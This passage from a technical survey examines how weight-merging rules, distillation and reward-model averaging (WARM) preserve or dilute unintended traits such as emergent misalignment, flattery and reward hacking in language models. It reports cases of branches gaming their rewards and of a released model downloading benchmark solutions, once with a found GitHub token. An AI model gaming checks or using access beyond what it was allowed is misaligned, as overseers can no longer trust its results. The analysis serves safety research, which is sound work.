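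As in the random deletion that Lan and colleagues tried, the expected output of a linear layer stays the same, but the actual output varies randomly. The variation is smaller when a behaviour depends on more entries. If n entries contribute equally and in the same direction, the random error has a standard deviation of √(p/((1 − p)n)) relative to their total contribution. For p = 0.9 this is 3/√n. A trait that depends on 10,000 entries would vary by about 3%, while one that depends on a single entry would usually vanish and occasionally become ten times as strong.

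Experiments suggest that most of a fine-tuned model's skills are spread across many parameters. Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% of the parameter changes from fine-tuning, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance, provided they rescaled the rest. Without rescaling, dropping 30% or 40% clearly hurt performance. The method also failed on models with long continued pretraining, whose parameters had moved by around 0.03.

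### RAM

RAM (reinforced agent merging) comes from Yuan and colleagues' study of the three agents. They wanted to avoid dividing a lone change by the number of branches when most of those branches had nothing to say about the parameter. Let Aⱼ be the set of branches that changed parameter j by more than a threshold of 0.00001. RAM averages over those branches only:

τⱼ = (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ τᵢⱼ over the branches in Aⱼ, and τⱼ = 0 if Aⱼ is empty.

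In the example, the lone change stays at 0.008, as does a change of 0.008 made in all four branches. A variant, RAM+, enlarges lone changes to compensate for what is lost by averaging shared parameters. It multiplies them by 1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2), where ρ is the number of parameters changed by both the branch and at least one other, divided by the number changed by that branch alone. The factor can reach 1.2, which would turn 0.008 into 0.0096. A trait in that branch could be slightly stronger after the merge than before.

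To test whether changes found in only one agent matter, the researchers added one agent's unique changes, and no others, to the base model. Performance rose sharply in that agent's own field and hardly changed in the others. When the researchers reduced the same changes to a third of their size, as averaging three agents would, performance in that field dropped sharply. Over twelve tests, the full RAM merge averaged 64.8 and RAM+ averaged 66.6, compared with 60.0 for TIES and 58.3 for task arithmetic.

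RAM's protection depends on the other branches leaving a parameter almost untouched. If one of them had moved it by 0.00002, RAM would average over two branches and the result would fall to about 0.004. If all three other branches had moved it that much, the result would fall to 0.002, the same as in a plain average. Supervised fine-tuning typically changes most parameters at least slightly, so RAM should behave much like averaging on fine-tuned branches. Even among the reinforcement-learning agents, a trait in one branch may not depend on parameters that only that branch changed. Only 6.3% of the parameters changed by the coding agent were changed by no other agent, compared with 40.8% for the tool-use agent and 47.5% for the memory agent.

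### The example under each rule

| Rule | One branch changed the parameter by +0.008 | All four branches did |
|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 0.0032 | 0.0128 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| SLERP in pairs, task vectors orthogonal | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TIES, entry survives trimming | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| TIES, entry does not survive | 0 | 0 |
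| DARE with p = 0.9, then average | 0.02 (10% chance) or 0 | 0.008 on average |
| RAM | 0.008 | 0.008 |

### ISO-merger

*ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) combines whole matrices instead of single entries. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions and the columns of U are output directions, and both are called singular vectors. Σ holds the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix scales each input direction when mapping it to the matching output direction.

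ISO-merger keeps the singular values of the base model, Σ₀, and merges only the changes in the singular vectors. For each branch it computes ΔUᵢ = Uᵢ − U₀ and ΔVᵢ = Vᵢ − V₀, after matching the signs of the vectors and projecting the changes onto directions that keep the columns orthonormal to first order. It drops the changes to the 10% of singular vectors with the smallest singular values. To first order, the remaining changes alter the weights by

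gᵢ = ΔUᵢ Σ₀ V₀ᵀ + U₀ Σ₀ ΔVᵢᵀ.

The rule then picks a coefficient cᵢ for each branch so that the combined change, measured along each branch's own direction, has the full length of that branch's change:

Σₖ cₖ ⟨gᵢ, gₖ⟩ = ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ for every branch i,

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the products. A small added term keeps the equations stable, and fixed limits prevent extreme coefficients. The merged matrix is

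W = U⋆ Σ₀ V⋆ᵀ, with U⋆ = polar(U₀ + Σ cᵢΔUᵢ) and V⋆ = polar(V₀ + Σ cᵢΔVᵢ),

where polar returns the nearest matrix with orthonormal columns.

If four branches make equally large changes to a matrix and every pair of changes has cosine similarity s, the equations give each branch a coefficient of c = 1/(1 + 3s). Unrelated changes (s = 0) get c = 1 and go in at full strength. Identical changes (s = 1) get c = 0.25, as in an average, so together they add the shared change once instead of four times. A trait found in only one branch gets the coefficient of that branch's whole change to the matrix, so at s = 0.2 it would go in at 0.625 of its strength even if no other branch had changed anything related to it. Zhu and colleagues note that full strength to first order does not guarantee that a capability survives.

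Keeping the base model's singular values discards little of the weight change made by reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the discarded part was about 2% of the change's length after reinforcement learning, but 32% after supervised fine-tuning. A trait that a branch picked up in fine-tuning may therefore be weakened in this step, though nobody has measured by how much. When three specialists in coding, tool use and long-document memory were merged, ISO-merger averaged 63.8 over ten tests, compared with 62.9 for RAM, 62.4 for TIES and 61.9 for task arithmetic. The differences are larger for single specialists. Task arithmetic retained 92.9% of the memory specialist's score, while ISO-merger retained 99.5%.

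### A comparison on an unintended trait

These results all concern skills. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) compares five merging rules on a trait that nobody trained for. It uses models that other researchers fine-tuned on bad advice in a narrow field such as medicine. These models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. The branches are LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes trained while the base model stays frozen. The main experiment merges these adapters with harmless ones, and an appendix repeats the merge with different rules.

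The table gives retention of broad misalignment first and of narrow bad advice second. Each figure is based on 480 answers, and α is the misaligned branch's share. Magnitude pruning keeps the largest changes and leaves out the sign vote.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.9 | Qwen2.5-14B, α = 0.75 | Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.9 | Llama-3.1-8B, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 85% / 85% | 36% / 57% | 63% / 82% | 25% / 53% |
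| DARE | 86% / 85% | 50% / 66% | 71% / 87% | 38% / 60% |
| Magnitude pruning | 76% / 82% | 37% / 57% | 70% / 87% | 20% / 41% |
| TIES | 48% / 66% | 19% / 44% | 39% / 65% | 20% / 29% |
| DARE with TIES | 55% / 73% | 25% / 48% | 37% / 73% | 15% / 36% |

Linear merging and DARE best preserved the behaviour found in one branch, and TIES, with or without DARE, preserved it worst. This order mostly held across mixing weights, although Zhou and Rodolà state that it is the same at every weight. There are a few exceptions, such as the tie between TIES and magnitude pruning on Llama at α = 0.75. On both models, the gap between the best- and worst-preserving rules is clear until the behaviour is nearly gone. At α = 0.5, the behaviour was not measurable under any rule. TIES weakened the narrow behaviour as well as the broad one, so its effect was not specific to the unintended trait.

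### Why TIES did worse than the example suggests

In the single-parameter example, TIES either removes a change made by only one branch or keeps four times as much of it as averaging does. In the experiment, TIES kept less than linear merging almost everywhere. One likely reason is that few parameters were changed by only one branch. Both adapters came from fine-tuning and probably changed most of the parameters they covered, so TIES would have had to resolve an overlap at nearly all of them.

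The mixing weight may explain more of the gap. The published TIES formula has no mixing weight, so a comparison over α has to add one. If the comparison multiplies each task vector by its mixing weight before the three TIES steps, then at α = 0.75 a lone change of 0.008 that survives trimming becomes 0.006, as in the linear merge. If the harmless branch also raises that parameter by 0.001, the linear merge gives 0.75 × 0.008 + 0.25 × 0.001 = 0.00625, while TIES averages the two weighted entries and gives half as much. Under this assumption, TIES would keep about half as much of the change as the linear merge where the branches agree, and slightly more where they disagree.

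Trimming alone seems to explain less of TIES's effect. On Qwen at α = 0.75, magnitude pruning retained 37% of the broad misalignment, about the same as linear merging, while TIES retained 19%. Zhou and Rodolà give no trimming density for this comparison, so the two rules may have trimmed by different amounts. But a separate test without a merge partner supports the same conclusion. Keeping only the largest 25% of the Qwen adapter's changes preserved 74% of the broad misalignment and 86% of the narrow behaviour. On Llama, the figures were 57% and 80%.

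Keeping a random 25% of the changes preserved practically nothing. DARE also keeps a random subset but did well, probably because it restores the expected size of the changes before merging them, whereas the random test as described has no rescaling step. Keeping a random 75% without rescaling has roughly the same effect as multiplying the whole task vector by 0.75, and retention on Qwen was fairly close to that of the linear merge at α = 0.75 (48% and 67%, against 36% and 57%). For a behaviour that rests on many parameters, the formula predicts that DARE will give results similar to linear merging. DARE's lead of 13 or 14 points at α = 0.75 is not explained by the formula and might come from a lucky random draw or sampling noise.

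The example also covers only weight changes, not the behaviour they cause. A linear merge at α = 0.75 keeps three-quarters of a weight change found in one branch, yet the broad misalignment fell to about a third of its original rate on Qwen and a quarter on Llama. As the log-odds calculation in the previous section showed, a behaviour can fade much faster than the weight changes that cause it, so a modest extra loss of those changes under TIES could greatly reduce the behaviour.

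### Rules that protect skills can protect flaws

Zhou and Rodolà did not test RAM or ISO-merger, the two rules that *K2-Horizon* combines for its largest model. Both rules are designed to carry a specialist's changes into the merged model at full strength. Their formulas use the size, position and overlap of the changes, regardless of whether the resulting behaviour is wanted. If a specialist learned to game tests during reinforcement learning, and the changes behind this habit don't overlap with other branches' changes, RAM should preserve the habit for the same reason that it preserves coding skill. This is an inference from the formulas, as the experiments with both rules measured skills and did not track an unintended trait from a branch into the merge.

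One published result fits the inference. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *ResMerge*, merged three reasoning specialists trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Reinforcement learning had nearly destroyed one specialist's ability to call software tools. That specialist scored 1.5% on a test of parallel function calls, compared with 63% for the base model and 47% and 56.5% for the other two specialists. The task-arithmetic merge scored 37.5% on this test, and the RAM and TIES merges scored zero. Those two merges still solved more than 72% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, about as many as the best specialist, so they had not broken down in general.

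RAM and TIES may have kept the one specialist's flaw at full strength while task arithmetic weakened it, though Sun and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Rules that keep changes found in only one specialist at full strength also move the merged model further from the base. That alone could disrupt the exact format of a function call, even if every specialist could produce it. Merging the two sound specialists without the damaged one would show which explanation is right.

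A merging rule can introduce a weakness that none of the original models had. Yuan and colleagues merged three agents based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using DARE followed by task arithmetic. The merged model followed 59.1% of the instructions in a standard test, compared with 69.9% for the base model and at least 67.6% for each agent. Merging with RAM instead gave 67.4%.

RAM doesn't pass on every flaw either. In the same researchers' main experiment, the coding agent had become worse at answering questions about long documents, scoring 44.2% on one test where the base model scored 58.6%. The RAM merge scored 79.7%, slightly more than the memory specialist. That specialist had trained on this ability, so its changes could outweigh the coding agent's. By contrast, none of Sun and colleagues' three specialists had trained on tool use. A flaw in one branch may survive most easily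 when no other branch has learned the opposite behaviour. This is likely for habits that the other specialists' training never touched, such as flattery or test gaming.

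## Where averaging enters production post-training

The effect of a merge on an unintended trait depends partly on when the merge happens. A merge just before release can dilute a trait present in one branch. If more training follows the merge, whatever remains of the trait becomes part of the next starting point, and every later branch may share it. Developers' reports describe merges at both points, and some developers combine specialist models through their outputs instead of their weights.

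### Llama 3

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta describes six rounds of post-training for a family of models with up to 405 billion weights. In each round, the team collected new preference judgements and example answers. It trained a reward model, which scores answers, then fine-tuned the language model and applied DPO. At each of these three stages, it averaged models from experiments with different versions of the data or different hyperparameters. The models it averaged were therefore variants of one another rather than specialists in different tasks. At the end of pretraining, the team also averaged checkpoints saved while the learning rate fell to zero.

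Meta describes averaging in post-training in one sentence, which leaves out how many models went into each average, how the team chose and weighted them, and how much averaging helped. Without the mixing weights, nobody outside Meta can estimate how much averaging diluted a trait found in one branch.

Repeated rounds can also reverse the dilution of a trait. To make fine-tuning data, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Suppose averaging has cut flattery to 10% of answers. The chance that at least one of 30 samples is flattering is still 96%, and if the reward model prefers flattery, a flattering sample becomes a training example. Every branch in the next round then learns from it, so a trait that only one branch had becomes common to all of them.

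Meta does not describe such a case, but it did find unwanted patterns in its mostly model-generated training data. The data from early rounds had too many emojis and exclamation points and an overly apologetic tone, so Meta filtered and rebalanced it.

Meta also trained a coding specialist by branching off from the main pretraining run and training it on another trillion tokens, more than 85% of them code. Meta used this model to generate coding answers for later training. Averaging it with the main model might well have failed after so much separate training, given the high loss barriers between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its coding version.

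### Two rounds of specialists in Command A

Cohere's report *Command A* (2025) describes merging as the centre of post-training. Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions, then fine-tuned it into six specialists, for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents, and answering from retrieved sources. It merged these and used the result as the starting point for six more specialists, trained by reinforcement learning. It then merged those and trained the resulting model further to improve its style, until human preference scores stopped rising.

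Cohere used linear averages and found the mixing weights by manual and brute-force search. Averaging was attractive because it let the team rebalance the model's skills after training by changing the mixing weights, and let separate groups work in parallel, each with its own data, settings and training method.

If the first merge averages the six fine-tuned specialists equally, it keeps a sixth of each one's weight changes. In the invented example, a specialist that praises a weak essay 95% of the time would lead to a merged model that does so about 5.6% of the time. All six reinforcement-learning specialists would start at that rate, so the second merge would not dilute the behaviour further, and a reward that happened to favour it could build it up again. A habit that first appears in one of the reinforcement-learning specialists goes through only the second merge and then the polishing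 stage.

Safety was one of the six specialisms, so only one branch at each stage received the extra safety training. Merging would dilute that training just as it would dilute an unwanted habit, and Cohere had to find a mixing weight that kept enough of it without weakening the model too much in other areas. Training after the merge recovered some of the scores that merging had lowered.

### Merging before post-training

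Some developers merge earlier. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-weight model that Meta built for phones and wearable devices. In the last phase of pretraining before compression, Meta trained parallel specialists on different domains, each for just 500 steps on 60 million tokens, and averaged them, giving each domain its own weight in the average. The merged model did better than the individual specialists in most cases. The method worked only if the model was already stable and the specialists stayed close to it. Under the same conditions, a merged model's outputs should also be close to a weighted average of its specialists' outputs.

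Averaging does not always help. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) compared merges of checkpoints with the single checkpoint they had selected. The merges scored slightly better in German and slightly worse in English, so the better choice depends on how much the developer values each language.

### A merge in daily use at a company

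*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of choosing a merge. The team built a model that answers 116 million requests a month from more than 200 internal applications at the Russian company T-Tech. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on all their data together, then used reinforcement learning to train one branch each for general chat, instruction following and function calling (using software tools).

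Each branch exploited its reward. The instruction-following branch learned to write nearly empty answers that passed the formal checks, so the team penalised answers that a reward model scored below the average reference answer. The function-calling branch called a tool in unclear cases. Adding examples in which no tool fitted the request raised its score for recognising such cases from 78.3 to 88.5 in a check at this model size. The general branch tended towards long answers, so the team added a length penalty.

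T-Tech made these corrections before merging, while each habit was at full strength and easy to notice. Merging could have hidden some of the habits. For example, if one branch writes too little and another too much, the merged model's average answer length may look normal even though both habits persist on different kinds of prompts.

The team used SLERP to merge the instruction-following branch with the function-calling branch, then merged the result with the general branch. They chose the coefficients by grid search on validation data. In the first merge, the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer had different coefficients. The search range for attention included 0 and 1, values at which the attention part comes entirely from one branch. A merge of this kind has no single mixing weight α, so how much of a trait it keeps depends on where in the network the trait's weight changes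 are.

The published scores show that the merged model kept more of some branches' gains than others. For each of the three branches, the last column gives the share of its improvement over the shared starting model that the merged model kept.

| Branch and test | Starting model | Branch | Merged model | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, T-Tech's own requests | 66.00 | 70.73 | 69.57 | 75% |
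| Instruction following, Russian | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.799 | 30% |
| Function calling, Russian | 58.18 | 66.73 | 65.96 | 91% |
| Function calling, English | 68.59 | 72.25 | 72.27 | about 100% |

The team searched for coefficients that would preserve these skills, but still lost 70% of the gain in instruction following, possibly in part because the general branch had become slightly worse at it than the starting model (0.773), so the two branches had changed this skill in opposite directions. This merge could have kept almost all of an unmeasured trait or very little of it, and nobody could tell which from the coefficients alone.

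The order of merging mattered too. Adding the general branch last gave an average of 69.0 on T-Tech's own requests, compared with 65.1 and 66.0 for the other two orders. Tsymboi and colleagues attribute this to SLERP's dependence on input order, but they applied SLERP to the full weights, where it should be close to a linear average for branches this similar. A simpler explanation is that the order changes each branch's share. The second step used a coefficient of 0.8, so the last branch made up either 80% or 20% of the result.

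The team also tried training one model on all three rewards at once. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, joint training scored slightly higher than the merge on chat (70.27) but lower on instruction following (0.770) and Russian function calling (60.88). It came close to the merge on all the tests only when it started from the general branch and used 1.7 times the training budget. A short round of fine-tuning after the merge did not improve results overall, so the team dropped it. T-Tech's employees therefore use the merged weights straight from the search, without later training that might have removed an inherited trait.

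### K2-Horizon: a merge followed by heavy fine-tuning

The K2 Team chose merging over distillation to combine the five reinforcement-learning specialists of its largest model. The team used ISO-merger for the parameters that process every token and RAM for the rest, and weighted the specialists equally. In the table, "specialist" means the branch trained for the skill in question, and "released" means the model after the final fine-tuning.

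| Test | Base | Specialist | Merged | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 72.8 |
| Customer service (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 | 34.0 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 | not comparable |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 | not given |
| Factual accuracy (Omniscience) | 23.5 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
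| Non-hallucination (Omniscience) | 15.1 | 20.8 | 34.9 | 74.7 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | no specialist | 46.1 | 70.2 |

The merged model kept about two-thirds of the customer-service specialist's gain and nearly all of the gain on expert questions. It beat the specialist on each of the other five tests that had one. It also improved at command-line work, although the team hadn't trained a specialist for it.

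The non-hallucination score is the most relevant one here because it measures a disposition. It rises when a model abstains instead of guessing at an answer it doesn't have. The instruction-following specialist was trained for this directly. On answerable questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.25 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above 25%. On unanswerable questions, only abstaining was rewarded. The specialist gained 5.7 points over the base model, while the merged model gained 19.8. Factual accuracy changed by only one point, so the merged model had mainly become more cautious.

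The K2 Team interprets such results as positive transfer between specialists. It reports the score only for the specialist trained to abstain, so another branch may have changed more. Several branches may also have become slightly more cautious, and merging rules that keep separate changes at full strength could have added these shifts together. The stronger tendency to abstain was welcome here, but if the same thing happened with flattery, testing the most flattering branch would underestimate how much the merged model flatters.

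After the merge, the team fine-tuned the model on another 330 billion tokens, which took 8.6 days, compared with 4.7 days for reinforcement learning. Models from two other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, generated most of the examples. In the first and longest phase, the team did not filter out incorrect examples. This much training could remove traits that survived the merge and introduce traits from the models that generated the examples.

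The K2 Team tracked one unwanted behaviour through the whole pipeline. In command-line tasks, the model sometimes got stuck sending interrupt or exit commands for five or more turns in a row. These loops occurred in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after the merge and under 1% after fine-tuning. The specialists had all inherited the behaviour from their common starting point, and none had been trained in this type of terminal, so merging them could not dilute it. Reinforcement learning and merging did change the loops, which now rarely repeated the same commands word for word. The fine-tuning examples then taught the model to wait for the terminal instead.

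The origin of another habit, looking up solutions, is harder to trace. The team audited 500 successful command-line attempts by the released model, and a judge model flagged 24 as cheating. In four of these, the model had downloaded the benchmark's solutions, once after finding a GitHub access token. During reinforcement learning, a misconfigured GitHub token had at first let agents reach the team's private repositories, where they could find solutions to their tasks. A specialist might have learned to look for solutions this way. The team does not connect this access to the later downloads, and it audited only the released model, so the habit could equally have come from the base model or the later fine-tuning.

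### Distillation from several teachers

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation is the main alternative to merging. The developer trains specialists as before but uses them as teachers for a separate student model. The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that kind of prompt then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the basic version, the loss for one answer is

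Σₜ KL( student(· | hₜ) ‖ teacher(· | hₜ) ),

where hₜ is the prompt and everything the student has written before position t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are the same.

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lists several recent models trained this way. DeepSeek-V4's developers combined specialists mainly through multi-teacher distillation, and MiMo-V2's developers treated the method as a form of reinforcement learning. GLM-5's final stage used on-policy distillation to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. Merging and distillation can also be combined. The K2 Team merged two specialists for its smallest model and then refined the result by multi-teacher distillation. Rio 3.5, released by the city of Rio de Janeiro, also went through a merge followed by distillation.

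Distillation has no mixing weight that shrinks a trait. Suppose a teacher opens its reply to a weak essay with praise 95% of the time and the student does so 2% of the time. The divergence at the token where the praise begins is about 2.8 nats, and it reaches zero only when the student also praises 95% of the time. If the developer uses this teacher for essay prompts, the student may pick up the habit at nearly full strength. An equal merge of the two models would have moved the student only about halfway toward the teacher in log-odds.

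But the developer also decides which prompts each teacher grades. If the flattering model is the coding teacher, it never grades the student's answers about essays, so the loss doesn't directly train the student to flatter there. Merging can't be limited to certain prompts in this way, because it adds the coding branch's weight changes to a model that answers every kind of prompt. Limiting the coding teacher to coding prompts wouldn't keep the loss from directly training the student to game tests, because a teacher that games tests would grade exactly the prompts on which it does so.

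The student writes all the answers, so it may never reach the situations where a teacher's habit appears. Wang and colleagues point out that this basic loss gives no learning signal for behaviour that the student rarely produces. A habit that the teacher shows only after an unusual opening could therefore fail to pass to the student.

The effects of distillation can still spread beyond the prompts used. In one test in the paper, a model that had just learned e-commerce tasks was distilled on search prompts from its own earlier search checkpoint. Its search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but its retail score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. The size of the side effects is uncertain because four of the model's other scores are identical to those of a differently trained model elsewhere in the paper, possibly because of a copying error.

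### A controlled comparison

*ACLArena* compares these methods on one model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which learned mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction following one after another. Later stages damaged earlier skills, so the researchers tried to repair the final checkpoint. Distillation used the checkpoint from the end of each stage as the teacher for that stage's task. A second method fine-tuned the final checkpoint on selected answers from separately trained specialists. The merge was a uniform average of the four checkpoints.

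| Model | Mathematics | Search | Retail tasks | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the stage for that skill | 25.8 | 45.2 | 34.0 | 84.8 |
| Final checkpoint | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| After distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| After fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Average of four checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |

Distillation gave the best balance of the three repairs. Merging recovered some mathematics and search, but lost more than half of the retail score.

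The result says little about merging parallel specialists, because these four checkpoints came from one continuous run. Write δ₁ to δ₄ for the weight changes made in the four stages. The first checkpoint contains only δ₁, the second contains δ₁ + δ₂, and so on, so their average is

θ₀ + δ₁ + ¾δ₂ + ½δ₃ + ¼δ₄.

A uniform average of successive checkpoints thus favours early training. It keeps all the weight changes from the first stage, mathematics, but only half of those from e-commerce and a quarter of those from the last stage, instruction following. The same fractions would apply to the weight changes behind an unwanted habit learned in any of these stages.

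The scores did not change in proportion to these fractions. E-commerce training had raised the retail score from 2.0 to 34.0, and the average kept about 31% of that gain with half of the weight changes. The last stage had raised the instruction score from 41.3 to 84.8, and the average kept about 77% of that gain with a quarter of the changes. Changes from other stages also affect both scores, so these figures don't isolate each stage's contribution. But they show that in a realistic training sequence, averaging can preserve more of a late behaviour than of an earlier one, even when it keeps a smaller fraction of the late stage's weight changes.

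### Selection by benchmark

Developers choose merges by benchmark scores, so they can select against a trait only if a benchmark measures it. T-Tech could correct its model's excessive tool calls because its test set included requests for which no tool was suitable.

The search can even favour an unwanted trait by accident. Suppose a coding branch tends to flatter, as in the invented example, and raising its mixing weight from 0.5 to 0.75 adds one point to the merged model's coding score. A search based on that score would choose 0.75, and the rate of flattery would rise from 38% to 78%. The risk is more direct if the trait itself raises the benchmark score. Language models judge many chat benchmarks, and if a judge gives higher scores to praise or long answers, the search will tend to select merges that produce them.

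Developers often test a model's dispositions too late to guide the merge. The K2 Team's published comparison of the base, specialist and merged models covers skills and hallucination. The team ran its safety evaluation, 88 sets of chat prompts that include tests of flattery and over-refusal, on the released models. The largest model answered harmless but suspicious-looking requests more readily than its predecessor (0.800 against 0.637, where higher is better), but was worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training (0.918 against 0.967). Without the same tests on the specialists and the merged model, it is impossible to tell whether these changes came from a branch, the merge or the fine-tuning.

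Outsiders usually know even less about closed models. *K2-Horizon* compares its largest model with GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and the table leaves even their parameter counts blank. Customers can test how such a model behaves, but without its branches they can't tell whether a merge weakened a habit, strengthened it or had no effect. Some companies do describe how they combine specialists. According to Wang and colleagues, Microsoft fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on filtered answers from several specialist checkpoints, then used a short reinforcement learning stage to improve safety and style and reduce over-refusal. They also note that technical reports of this kind give few training details and rarely compare methods under controlled conditions. The K2 Team has published its merging code and intermediate checkpoints from every training stage, so outside researchers can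 look for a trait before and after a production merge.

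## Averaging reward models: WARM

If a reward model scores flattery too highly, every policy (the language model in training) trained on its scores can learn to flatter. Developers can average the weights of reward models, as they do with policies. This may weaken the pressure that creates a disposition, whereas merging policies acts on dispositions they already have.

### How a scoring error becomes a habit

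A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for an answer y to a prompt x. It learns from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred y⁺ to y⁻, by minimising

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This loss falls whenever the preferred answer scores higher, regardless of why the rater preferred it. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues point out in *WARM* (2024) that tired or confused raters may fall back on simple cues such as length, bullet points or politeness. The reward model can then learn to reward the cue itself.

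Reward hacking means that a policy gets higher scores by exploiting such errors instead of giving better answers. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) observed a clear case when they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. The preferred summaries in the preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, but reinforcement learning about doubled the length of the model's summaries.

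A short calculation shows how a small error can have such a large effect. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀. The optimal policy, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out in slightly different notation, is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

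Suppose flattering answers get a bonus of 0.5 and all answers otherwise score the same. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum adds 0.5/0.1 = 5 to the log-odds of flattery. A policy that starts by flattering in 1.8% of answers (log-odds of −4) ends up flattering in 73% (log-odds of +1).

### How WARM builds a reward model

WARM stands for "weight averaged reward models". Ramé and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested it on Reddit summaries, using small PaLM language models and preference labels from a larger one. The method has four steps:

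1. Fine-tune a language model on good summaries and save checkpoints along the way. Give each checkpoint the same scoring layer, trained beforehand while the rest of the network stayed fixed.
2. Train several reward models on the same preference data. The researchers trained ten, each seeing the examples in a different order. They also varied the learning rate, the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) and the starting checkpoint, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps.
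3. Rank the reward models by accuracy on unfamiliar summaries and average the weights of the best M, φ = (1/M) Σ φᵢ.
4. Use the averaged model as the reward in reinforcement learning.

The different starting checkpoints make the reward models more varied, but all ten still share the same pretraining and the early part of fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues found that interpolating between the weights of two of these reward models gave models whose accuracy was at least the weighted average of the original two accuracies, so linear connectivity held. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run helped less, because the checkpoints were too similar or the early ones too inaccurate.

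The older alternative is a score ensemble, which runs every reward model on each answer and averages the scores. An ensemble of six needs about six times the memory and computation of a single model throughout reinforcement learning. WARM also requires training all six, but then runs only the single averaged model.

### Averaging weights compared with averaging scores

Under the linear approximation, averaging the weights of models that are close together should give almost the same result as averaging their scores. On unfamiliar summaries, both methods were about 76% accurate, with weight averaging slightly ahead.

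To find a difference between weight averaging and score averaging, Ramé and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs. A reward model can fit a randomly swapped label only by memorising that example. Each of the two models featured in the paper reproduced a little under half of the swapped labels. The weight average reproduced fewer of them than the score average and was slightly worse on the correct training labels, but it did better on unfamiliar summaries. They call this last advantage large, though it was less than one percentage point in the featured pair.

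The researchers explain the result with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer picks out features of an answer, and the second turns them into a score. Suppose each run learns feature j with probability pⱼ, and runs that don't learn it leave it out of both layers. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a strength of pⱼ, the share of runs that use it. Averaging the weights scales the feature by pⱼ in each layer, and the layers multiply, so its strength is pⱼ². With L such layers, it would be pⱼ to the power L. A feature learned by every run has pⱼ = 1 and keeps its full strength under both methods.

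For a fixed set of M reward models of which k use the feature, the same reasoning gives k/M for scores and (k/M)² for weights. Applied to the flattery bonus with six reward models and β = 0.1, this produces the following rates of flattery after training:

| Reward models with the bonus | Average of scores | Average of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 3 of 6 | 18% | 6.0% |
| 6 of 6 | 73% | 73% |

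The squared term depends on each run learning the feature in both layers. A pretrained language model probably already represents an answer's length or friendly tone, so the runs may differ only in how much they reward it. In that case only the second layer varies, and averaging weights leaves k/M of the bonus, the same as averaging scores. The extra protection is therefore more plausible for memorised details than for cues like length and tone.

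Averaging also leaves a small incentive that long training can exploit. If β is 0.01 instead of 0.1, a bonus in one of the six reward models would raise flattery at the optimum to nearly 99% under score averaging and to 7% under weight averaging with the squared term. A training run that stops early would not reach these rates, so averaging should delay reward hacking more reliably than it prevents it.

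### What happened when policies trained on the averaged reward

Ramé and colleagues first tested WARM by best-of-N selection, which draws N summaries of a post from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. They used values of N up to 1,000. Summaries selected by WARM won up to 92.5% of comparisons with randomly chosen ones, and no other selection method beat the average of six reward models. Quality kept improving as N grew, so best-of-N exposed little reward hacking.

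The reinforcement learning experiments were much more revealing. The researchers scored each policy with a separate, larger reward model not used in training. Whichever reward the policy was trained on, this score rose at first, then collapsed as the policy continued to optimise its training reward. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the peak or delayed the collapse. With two reward models, averaging weights also did clearly better than averaging scores, but the researchers didn't test larger score ensembles because of the cost. WARM stayed ahead when 25% of the labels were swapped.

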